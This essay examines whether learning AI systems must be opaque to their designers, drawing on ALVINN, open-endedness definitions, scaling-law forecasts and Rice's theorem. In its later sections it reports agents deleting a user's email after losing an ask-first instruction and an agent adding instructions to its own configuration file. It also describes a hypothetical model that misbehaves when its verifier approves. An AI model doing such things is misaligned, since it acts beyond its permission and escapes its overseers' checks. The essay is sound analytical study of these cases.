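# Must systems that acquire new capabilities be opaque to their designers?

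## The claim and the kinds of opacity

A machine that learns gains abilities that nobody programmed into it. Many people have concluded that its makers cannot really understand it, and often that this must be so, because the new abilities did not come from them. Such a machine is usually called "opaque" or "a black box". The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed that engineers build a simple "child machine" and educate it, which he thought would be quicker than writing out an adult mind by hand. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

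People who quote the remark tend to drop its second half, where Turing adds that the teacher may still be able "to some extent to predict his pupil's behavior". He was already distinguishing between knowing what happens inside the machine and predicting what it will do. He expected the teacher's ignorance to be greatest late in the machine's education. Even so, he wrote that an experimenter who can trace the cause of some weakness in the machine can probably think of a change that will improve it.

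Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that there are two levels of rules. The rules that govern learning stay fixed, while the rules that learning changes have "only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it sets a fixed procedure by which legislators can change ordinary laws.

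The *learning procedure* is the fixed, human-written rule by which a system changes itself in response to data or experience. The *learned program* is what that procedure produces, and it determines how the system behaves. In one of Turing's experiments, the learning procedure made whatever the machine did just before a punishment signal less likely to happen again, and whatever it did just before a reward signal more likely. The habits the machine has after a long run of such signals are its learned program. The *designer* means the people who build the system and choose how it learns, working with their ordinary tools and limited time. A designer can know every line of the learning procedure and still know very little about the learned program.

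### A network that steered by the grass

Most learning systems today are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit in the bottom layer takes in one piece of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, and sends a number along its connections to the next layer. Each connection has a strength, called its *weight*, which multiplies the number; a negative weight makes the receiving unit less active. The receiving unit adds up its inputs, applies a simple mathematical rule and passes the result on, until the top layer produces an answer. *Training* sets the weights. The computer repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, compares the network's answer with the right one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. Back-propagation is the standard method for calculating these adjustments.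 After training, the weights and the layout of the units are the learned program, though they don't look like a program. Davide Castelvecchi explained in *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, 2016) that the network's information is spread over the strengths of many connections, so no particular place holds a given fact.

Dean Pomerleau ran into the consequences around 1991, while teaching a van to steer as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes the system, ALVINN, in enough detail to rebuild it. Software shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels. Those 960 inputs fed four units in a middle layer, which fed 30 output units, each standing for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. The network had just under 4,000 weights, which is tiny by present standards.

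A person drove the van for about four minutes while the computer paired each picture with the driver's steering direction. Since a competent driver stays in the middle of the lane, these pictures alone would not have taught the network to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau therefore had the software make 14 more pictures from each one by shifting and rotating it, as if the van were up to 0.6 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course, and calculate the right steering for each. The new examples went into a store of 200, and the computer made one pass of back-propagation over the whole store about every two and a half seconds. Training took about a hundred passes.

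Pomerleau chose every part of this procedure, but he deliberately left open which parts of the picture the network should steer by. In a later account, *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, he described the shifted pictures as a message to the network: "I don't know what features in the image are important", but whatever they are, this is how they look from a different position.

One network learned to steer on a two-mile stretch of divided highway. It then drove a van by itself for about four miles, came to a bridge with concrete barriers along its edge, and swerved so badly that the safety driver had to take over. During training, the grass of the central strip had made a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the picture. The triangle grew as the van drifted left, so its size was a good guide to how far to turn right. Because grass lined the whole training stretch, the network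 ended up with large weights on the pixels in that corner and little weight on the middle and bottom of the picture, where the road was. It failed on the bridge because there was no grass there. Guardrails had a similar effect. On a set of 180 test pictures, the network's average steering error more than doubled for the 32 with a guardrail.

According to Scientific American, Pomerleau discovered the network's dependence on the grass only after extensive testing of how the software responded to different images. (Its details differ a little from the thesis, with a Humvee on city streets instead of a van on a highway.) But the thesis also contains a diagram of the weights running into each of the four middle units, which plainly shows the heavy reliance on the upper corners. So it is a bit too strong to say that testing was the only way to find out. Someone who knew where to look could have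 seen the dependence in the learned program, at least in a network this small. Neither account describes Pomerleau noticing it before the vehicle swerved.

It was not an isolated case. An earlier network had learned to follow a dirt road with a ditch on its right, and it wove from side to side when the van drove back with the ditch on its left. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau traced the weaving to the network's middle units, which detected the road itself only weakly and depended mostly on the ditch.

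Pomerleau's first attempt to repair the highway network failed. He added random speckle to the training pictures, a common way to stop a network from relying on accidental features of its examples. The network steered worse at every level of speckle he tried. This surprised him at first, but he then saw that the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass as the one clear thing in the picture. Next he had the software alter or paint in whole patches, mostly near the upper corners, in three quarters of the training presentations. The retrained network crossed the same bridge and drove on for 21.2 miles, until the width of the road changed. Pomerleau knew the learning procedure completely, but he guessed wrong about what a change to it would do and worked out the reason afterwards. One of the central claims of his thesis is that neural networks "are not just black boxes".

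### Three kinds of opacity

"Opaque" covers several complaints that people easily confuse. *Opacity of mechanism* means that the designer cannot say how the learned program turns inputs into outputs. It can occur without the other kinds. Suppose someone trains a small network to add two single digits. There are only a hundred possible questions, so the designer can try them all and then know every answer in advance. The designer also knows why 7 is the right answer to 3 plus 4, but may still have no idea how the weights produce it.

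*Opacity of behaviour* means that the designer cannot say in advance what the system will output. Turing described computers with an instruction to throw a die, or its electronic equivalent, and store the number. Someone who programs such a machine to print the number understands exactly how it works and why each step is there, but cannot predict what it will print next. A program that involves no chance can be similarly unpredictable to an onlooker who does not know its rules. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Turing knew how the program worked because he had written it. The program also learned nothing, so a system can baffle people without acquiring any new capability.

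With *opacity of justification* the designer can follow each step but cannot say why the step is a right or reasonable one. The computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi gave Scientific American a medical example that needs only a small extension to fit. A network trains on old mammograms, with labels for the women who went on to develop breast cancer, and comes to respond to markers in the tissue that predict cancer but that no doctor knows about. Now suppose that engineers locate one of the markers, a certain texture perhaps, and can say for any new picture whether the network will raise the alarm. The mechanism is clear and so is the behaviour. Why that texture should go with cancer, nobody can say, and a healthy woman who has to decide about surgery would very much like to know. (In this strict sense, a question about justification can only come up once somebody is able to follow the steps.)

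When the van swerved, the network was opaque to Pomerleau in both mechanism and behaviour. Once he found that it was steering by the grass, he could also judge that its rule was sensible on the training stretch but bad on a bridge. Each kind of opacity comes in degrees. Turing's teacher, for example, is largely ignorant of the pupil's mechanism but can partly predict its behaviour.

Philosophical writing on deep (many-layered) neural networks uses another pair of terms. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. Inference-opacity is close to opacity of mechanism, while training-opacity concerns the earlier stage of learning. A system can have one without the other. Take a spam filter that stores how often each of a million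 words appears in spam. Its training is not opaque, because anyone can check one of those numbers by counting, but no one can hold enough of them in mind to see why a very long message ended up in the wrong folder. Pomerleau's diagnosis explained both stages, tracing the swerve to the weights in the corner and those weights to the grass along the training road. Neither term covers whether anyone can predict the outputs or whether a step is reasonable, so the division into mechanism, behaviour and justification remains more useful for asking what a designer must fail to know.

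### The argument that learners must be opaque

The claim that a learning system has to be opaque rarely comes with its premises attached. Written out, they are roughly these:

1. A new capability is something that the designer did not put into the system.
2. What the designer did not put in, the designer did not foresee.
3. What the designer did not foresee, the designer does not understand.

It would follow that any system which acquires new capabilities is one that its designer does not understand.

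Two well-known figures disagreed in public about the opening premise in 1960. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His best evidence was a checkers program that used past games to adjust how much importance it gave to various features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of work and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers.

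Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the best-known program of this kind, and he replied in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes an extract. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, except for rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

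Both men can be right on the narrow point. Samuel put in the learning procedure and the list of features to consider, but not the learned weighting, which followed from these and from the games played. But Samuel's reply doesn't show that the programmer *understands* the result, because a person can lay down rules without knowing what follows from them. If "put in" means "explicitly wrote down", the premise that new capabilities were not put in is true and fairly harmless.

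Designers may foresee a capability that they did not put in themselves. Pomerleau wrote no steering rules, but he expected the network to learn to steer because he was training it to do so. He did not foresee that it would rely on the grass. This is common in teaching of any sort, and Turing's often overlooked clause about predicting the pupil more or less allows for it.

The serious gap is in the last premise, which changes tense. "Did not foresee" describes the designer before the learning took place, while "does not understand" describes the designer afterwards, when the learned program can be inspected, tested and altered. A designer who did not foresee what the system would learn can still come to understand it, just as investigators can explain an accident that nobody predicted. The premise also wrongly moves from foresight, which is mostly about behaviour, to understanding, which is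 mostly about mechanism.

Wiener granted that in principle people may be able to comprehend the elements of any machine's behaviour "sooner or later". He worried that this understanding might arrive long after the machine had finished its task, when it was no longer any use. His warning is therefore compatible with a full explanation that comes later. He could already explain one weakness of the checkers-playing machines, their clumsy endgame, by the fact that they mostly used the same strategy at every stage of play. So he had some understanding of how machines that outplayed their programmer worked.

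The argument concludes that learners *must* be opaque, so a single counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would be a system that acquired a capability its designer neither wrote in nor foresaw, but whose designer could later explain, with ordinary tools and in reasonable time, how the learned program produces that capability. It would not be enough for the designer to understand the learning procedure, which nobody denies is possible, or to predict the system's outputs reliably, which can be done without knowing how the program produces them.

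Pomerleau's grass example comes close to a counterexample. Nobody designed or foresaw the network's habit, yet Pomerleau explained it from particular weights, so in that case "unforeseen" did not imply "not understood". A defender of the argument can fairly answer that he explained only one habit, not everything the network did, and that a diagram of every weight is no help when there are billions of them. But this answer replaces the claim that such systems must be opaque with a claim about size and effort.

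Anyone who claims that these systems must be opaque has to explain why their designers would still not understand them after the learning is done. One possible reason is that an open-ended system, which keeps producing things that are novel to an observer who can still learn from them, might always do things its designer doesn't yet understand. Another is Rice's theorem in computability theory, which rules out any general method for deciding what programs do, and which some people think settles the question. Working out what a set of rules leads to might also take as much computation as running them. Or the system might be better at its task than the people trying to understand it, as the checkers program was.

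## What can be foreseen about an open-ended learner

The argument that learners must be opaque starts from novelty, which is a vague word. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) gives a definition precise enough to test. The paper mainly argues that a machine far more capable than people would have to be *open-ended*, meaning roughly that it keeps making discoveries. It defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if the things the system produces are both novel to that observer and learnable by that observer.

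### Two inequalities

A *system* produces a sequence of *artifacts*, which might be pictures, theorems, aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing program. An *observer* uses the artifacts seen so far to build a statistical model that predicts later ones. A *loss* scores each prediction, with higher numbers for worse predictions. When an observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t predicts the one at a later time T, the loss is ℓ(t, T), and its average over any chance events in the system is E[ℓ(t, T)].

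The system is *novel* if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at time t, then for every artifact produced after t, some later artifact will be harder for the observer to predict.

The system is *learnable* if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays the same and the observer watches for longer before predicting it. The longer wait must always help.

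Hughes and colleagues leave the question of whether the artifacts are interesting to the choice of loss, rather than including it in the definition. An observer who cares about a paper's method and not its font, for example, will score only predictions about the method. They require the observer to fix the loss without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent better ones and credit the system with them.

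A television that shows pure static fails the test. The observer gradually learns that every pixel is equally likely to take any brightness, which Hughes and colleagues count as learning. Once the observer knows the probabilities, the only remaining surprise comes from chance, which the definition averages out. Under the strict inequality, static fails even before the observer learns the probabilities. For someone who stopped watching after ten frames, frame 1,000 is exactly as hard to guess as frame 100, so no later frame is ever harder. A second television occasionally switches to a new channel whose pattern is unrelated to earlier ones. It can keep surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next.

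AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, qualifies as open-ended. Its artifacts are the successive policies, or rules for picking moves, that it reached during training. After enough training, it won with moves that professionals would hardly ever choose. People who studied its play could improve their results against it, yet it kept finding policies that beat even someone who had learned from the earlier ones.

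AdA, an agent that learns to carry out tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants, counts as open-ended only for a while. An observer tries to predict what each checkpoint, a copy of the agent saved during training, will be able to do. The training software favours tasks from which the agent has most to learn, so its skills build up in an order that a person can follow. The novelty began to level off after about a month of training, and Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA "finitely" open-ended. They attribute the levelling off to the limited variety of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network. The designers chose both limits, and in that sense had set a bound on how far the agent could surprise them.

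### A random walk that qualifies

A constructed example shows that the definition has little to do with hidden mechanisms. A program stores a single number, which starts at zero. At each step it tosses a fair coin and adds 1 for heads or subtracts 1 for tails. The resulting sequence is a *random walk*. The observer always predicts that the number will equal the last value they saw, and the loss is the squared error.

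Between time t and a later time T the program makes T − t tosses, and the error is the sum of the resulting steps. Squaring that sum gives the square of each step, which is always 1, plus the products of different steps, which average zero because they are +1 as often as −1. The expected loss is therefore T − t. An observer who stops watching at time 10 has an expected loss of 10 for the number at time 20 and 20 for the number at time 30. If the observer watches until time 19, the expected loss for the number at time 20 is only 1.

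Both inequalities hold at all times. T − t grows as the target moves later, which gives novelty, and shrinks as the observer watches longer, which gives learnability. So the program is open-ended, even for the person who wrote it. She knows the whole mechanism, but because the coin is fair, her best guess is still the last value.

So a system can be open-ended in this sense without having an opaque mechanism. The programmer lacks only the ability to predict its outputs. The example also suggests that the definition is too broad. Few people would call a coin-tossing counter a source of endless discovery, and an observer who waits learns only the counter's current value. It is also odd that static fails the test while a running total of static passes.

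Hughes and colleagues suggest a technique that would fix this, though they proposed it for a different problem, which is that experimenters can only estimate the average in the definition. The technique subtracts from the loss an estimate of the part that comes from pure chance. In the random walk, all of the loss comes from chance, so subtracting it leaves nothing to grow or shrink, and the counter no longer meets the definition.

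The repaired definition is closer to what people usually mean by discovery. If the remaining loss is not due to chance, then better knowledge or more calculation would remove it, so anyone who finds the system open-ended must lack enough knowledge or calculating power. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about Go, where an oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would never find a new policy novel. But an observer who lacks calculating power may still know the mechanism perfectly well, so even under the stricter definition, novelty doesn't imply that the mechanism is opaque.

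The observer need not be human, either. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in simple games, including one set in a kitchen. Their software repeatedly generates partners with whom the agent does much worse than an ideal teammate would, then trains the agent to do better with them. They count this as open-ended under the same definition, with the partners as artifacts and the agent as observer. The designers wrote the whole procedure, which they outline in eight lines. That the partners keep surprising the agent does not show that they surprise the designers.

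### When the observer can no longer keep up

Hughes and colleagues set out to formalize a remark by Lisa Soros, who also studies open-endedness, that observers of such a system will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect". Their definition therefore requires that an observer can't predict what the system will produce but can understand it afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that open-ended systems must be incomprehensible, because a system whose products people couldn't understand at all, even afterwards, would not be open-ended for them.

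An observer who catches up with a system may still understand little about it, because learnability requires only that predictions improve. In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. The earlier papers help the student predict the later ones, but they may not reveal how the laboratory picks its problems or who persuaded whom to drop an idea. Similarly, a Go player can win more games with an opening learned from AlphaGo without knowing how the network's weights produced it. Learning from a system's products reduces opacity of behaviour but can leave opacity of mechanism unchanged.

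Studying an open-ended system's best games doesn't reveal all of its behaviour. Researchers looking for weaknesses in re-creations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, found strategies that beat them and that even amateurs can learn. Hughes and colleagues cite this to show that an open-ended system may leave parts of its problem unexplored. Someone studying its best games could easily miss these weaknesses too.

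Human memory is also limited. Suppose someone reads Wikipedia in order of increasing difficulty. Each article helps with later ones until the reader starts to forget. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder to follow. Once forgetting begins, a longer history no longer guarantees better predictions, so learnability fails. Ability also limits what people can learn. An average Go player finds AlphaZero's policies novel earlier in training than an expert does, and at some point can no longer work out how to improve by studying them. A system can therefore stop being open-ended for one person while remaining open-ended for another person or for a machine with a larger memory.

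This is the worrying case for designers, because the system keeps changing after the people responsible for it have stopped learning from it. Hughes and colleagues warn that people who cannot understand the significance of new artifacts cannot give informed guidance. They suggest two remedies. One is interpretability research, which studies the system's internals. In 2024 they expected this to take a "formidable" effort in every new field unless researchers could automate it. The other is to build systems that are easier to interpret from the start, or whose goal is to teach the people observing them. Both remedies have drawbacks, but Hughes and colleagues treat the problem as one designers can work on rather than an unavoidable result of novelty.

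### From unpredictability to danger

Other researchers draw a stronger conclusion from the same definition. In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that unpredictability is built into open-ended systems. The novelty condition guarantees that, whatever an observer knows today, some later artifact will be harder to predict than any given earlier one. They infer that a safety check may not hold later. They define an artifact as acceptably safe if the harm the observer expects from it stays below some threshold, so a check that an earlier artifact passed no longer holds when a later one exceeds the threshold.

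However, the inequality concerns errors of prediction, so it cannot by itself support a conclusion about harm. The random walk becomes ever less predictable but is harmless. A program that composed increasingly ingenious chess problems might surprise its designers every week, yet they could still be confident that its next product would be a chess problem. Inferring danger from novelty requires the further premise that the unpredictable features of the artifacts are also the ones that affect how harmful they are. That premise is plausible for an agent with access to somebody's bank account. Sheth and colleagues accept something like this for alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and human values, which they say novelty and learnability alone cannot settle.

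The formula is also odd because it calculates the risk of both artifacts from what the observer knows at the time of the check. Read literally, it describes an observer who can already see that the later artifact will be too risky. The more frightening case is an observer whose estimate is low and wrong. To cover that case, the formula would have to compare the estimate with the actual harm.

The practical warning is better supported. Sheth and colleagues describe incidents with OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. In one, an agent working through a real email inbox had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the record of the session and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions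 to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Testing the agent with its original configuration would have been a poor guide to its behaviour after the change.

These systems are not fully open-ended, as the authors say. In both cases somebody later found out what had gone wrong, down to the lost instruction and the edited file. That fits Wiener's worry that explanations arrive too late better than it fits the idea that no explanation is possible.

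Sheth and colleagues also argue that open-ended systems are hard to trace. A small early difference can grow into a completely different history, so an investigator who reruns the system with one thing changed may not be able to tell what the change did. This makes it hard to explain why a system came to be as it is. It is less of an obstacle to explaining how the present version works, since an investigator can study a saved copy without recreating its past.

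Sheth and colleagues propose that designers could set a "complexity budget" that limits how much each artifact may differ from the one before, to give the people checking them a chance to keep up. This would slow discovery. They also argue that a system cannot improve on any two of speed, novelty and safety without losing some of the third. They support this claim with a diagram and some examples but do not derive it. Some critics reply that too much caution would hold up valuable research. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad limits on development.

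### Forecasting the loss

A designer cannot work out from the definition how soon foresight will fail, and has to learn this from experience. Most of that experience comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *pretraining*, their first and longest stage of training, these models learn to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. The *training loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. *Perplexity* expresses the loss as the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as unsure, which here is 10.

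In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many models of different sizes, and they found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the number of weights, the amount of text or the amount of computation goes up. A common form of the law for computation C is

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c,

where a, b and c are constants that researchers find by fitting the curve to real training runs, and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. The 2020 paper left out c and found b to be about 0.05. At that rate, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is a cut of about 11 per cent. The improvement is small but very regular, so developers can train a series of cheap models, fit the curve and read off the loss of an expensive one before they pay for it.

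OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve of this form to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after the main training run began, without using any partial results from it. The final loss was very close to the prediction, according to the model's technical report of March 2023.

OpenAI knew how well GPT-4 would predict text before the model existed, without knowing how its weights would do it. The forecast was a precise version of the partial prediction that Turing thought a teacher could make about a pupil's behaviour. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a predictor on a very large body of data. He recommends perplexity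 as a shared measure of progress for that process. So the part of AI development that researchers forecast best is also one they find especially hard to interpret.

The pretraining loss is only a partial guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model tries things, receives rewards for good results, and learns much of what it knows about writing code and solving scientific problems.

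Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much this matters, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose over time at 52 per cent of the rate for the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If that is typical, someone who watched only the loss would miss roughly half of recent progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

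### Why particular skills are harder to forecast

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better on average, but it does not show whether the model can now add three-digit numbers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which collected tasks, including simple arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they held that nobody could have predicted these abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

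The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers scored the tasks had created the jumps. Suppose, for example, that the right answer to a sum has ten digits, and that a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the score for complete answers goes from 0.1 per cent to 11, 35 and 90 per cent. The model seems to learn addition rather abruptly if researchers mark only complete answers, but they see gradual improvement if they count correct digits.

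Schaeffer and his co-authors found this pattern in real models. When they scored arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sharp jumps largely turned into smooth curves. In one large collection of tasks, more than nine in ten of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

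This is good evidence that many of the jumps did not come from sudden changes inside the models. But it is of limited help to a forecaster, because the smooth curve is useful only to someone who thought of the task beforehand and tested small models on it with the right measure. The all-or-nothing score also matters to an accountant who needs all ten digits to be correct, and that score does rise sharply.

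OpenAI's work on GPT-4 illustrates both points. Besides predicting the model's loss, OpenAI forecast how it would do on part of a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The forecast extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes smoothly, and it was close. The same report described a task on which extrapolation would have failed. Models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, regardless of whether the gambler had happened to win or lose. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, because they were increasingly swayed by the outcome, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

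### The record up to 2026

Forecasts of overall capability have been reasonably accurate while the underlying trend held. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 126 on it and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. From GPT-4 until early 2025, the best scores among conventional models rose by about 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024, and the best scores have since risen by about 14 points a year.

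The line through the reasoning models, which Epoch fitted to data from September 2026, gives about 168 for early November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which is at the upper edge of that interval. (Epoch changed its scoring method around then, but this moved the scores of strong models by only about a point on average.) Extending the older line would have given about 146. The newer line was fairly accurate two months ahead, but the older one could not have been used to predict that reasoning models would more than double the pace.

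Forecasts of individual benchmarks give a more mixed picture. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI and the survey's organisers later scored the answers. The writer Benjamin Todd joined another forecasting panel in August 2025, and his *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports how those predictions fared.

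| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Survey median | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | Survey median | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Survey median | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | Survey median | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
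| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |

How well people foresaw progress on FrontierMath evidently depended a good deal on who was forecasting. The survey's median forecast was almost perfect, although scores stood at only 2 per cent when the survey began, or 24 per cent for those who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Todd's forecast was 62 percentage points too low with three months of the year left. It was also lower than the survey's forecasters had expected a year sooner, even though Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel.

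Todd's forecast was more accurate for the length of task that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time the task takes a person. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Todd predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October. Both groups of forecasters misjudged the revenue of AI companies. The survey's median forecast for three leading companies at the end of 2025 was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

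The least accurate forecasts were about new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had assumed there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. Extrapolating benchmark scores could not have shown whether this gap existed, because the mistake was about which skills develop together.

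The index has a similar limitation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Todd attributes the earlier errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged the scale. When progress is steady in the logarithm of a score, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 per cent, so low early scores make a benchmark look much further from being solved than it is. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate. These errors, at least, came from misreading the evidence, and a forecaster could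 correct them without learning anything about what goes on inside a model.

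## What computability theory forbids and what it allows

Computability theory is the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. Mathematicians have known since 1936 that no general method can exist for answering some questions about programs. Several researchers have used this result to argue that nobody can be sure what an advanced AI will do. If they are right, it might explain why designers would still not understand a learned program after it has finished learning.

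### The halting problem

A program *halts* on an input if it eventually finishes and gives an answer. Some programs never halt, such as one that counts upwards in search of the largest whole number. The *halting problem* is to find one method that always correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt on that input. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year might finish the next day or might never finish.

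Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If a checking program could do this, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program. The contrary program would read the text of any program and run the checker to find out whether that program halts on its own text. It would then run forever if the result was yes and stop if the result was no. When the contrary program is given its own text, either result is wrong, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

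A yes-or-no question about programs is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Many individual cases are still easy. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, points out that people can recognise trivial loops, but programs can loop in ever more convoluted ways, and no fixed algorithm detects every loop.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to properties that depend only on which answers a program gives to which inputs, such as "adds 1 to every number". Whenever some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

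The proof turns the halting problem into a question about the property. Bédard's example is the property of adding 1. Let Adder be a program that certainly does this, and let Mystery be any program, together with an input, about which someone would like to know whether it halts. Now write a combined program that works as follows:

1. Receive a number and set it aside.
2. Run Mystery on its input and ignore the result.
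3. If Mystery finishes, run Adder on the number and give its answer.

The combined program adds 1 to every number, after a delay, if Mystery halts; otherwise it never reaches step 3 and never gives an answer. Anyone can write the combined program without knowing whether Mystery halts, so a method that could always tell whether a program adds 1 would also solve the halting problem, which no method can do.

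The same construction works for any other property. If a program that never answers lacks the property, we replace Adder with a program that has it. If a program that never answers has the property, as with "never gives an offensive answer", we replace Adder with a program that lacks it, and the combined program then lacks the property exactly when Mystery halts.

### From one program to all programs

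*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of argument to show that no algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether it would harm people. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to alignment. It shows that even with a perfect "judge", a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input, no algorithm can tell for every AI model whether all its outputs would pass. The paper's example is a model that contains a copy of the proposed verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and misbehaves if the verifier approves.

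This is a correct use of Rice's theorem, but it does not show that designers cannot understand what they build. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, while a designer needs an answer about only one program. For any one program, a trivial algorithm gives the right answer, either the one that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no". The designer still has to find out which of the two is right, and a proof about that program would settle it.

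Such a proof may not exist. Bédard shows that for every formal theory, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, some program runs forever but the theory cannot prove that it does. Otherwise anyone could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for a proof that it never halts, since eventually either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. But this gives no reason to think a particular designer's program is one of the unprovable cases.

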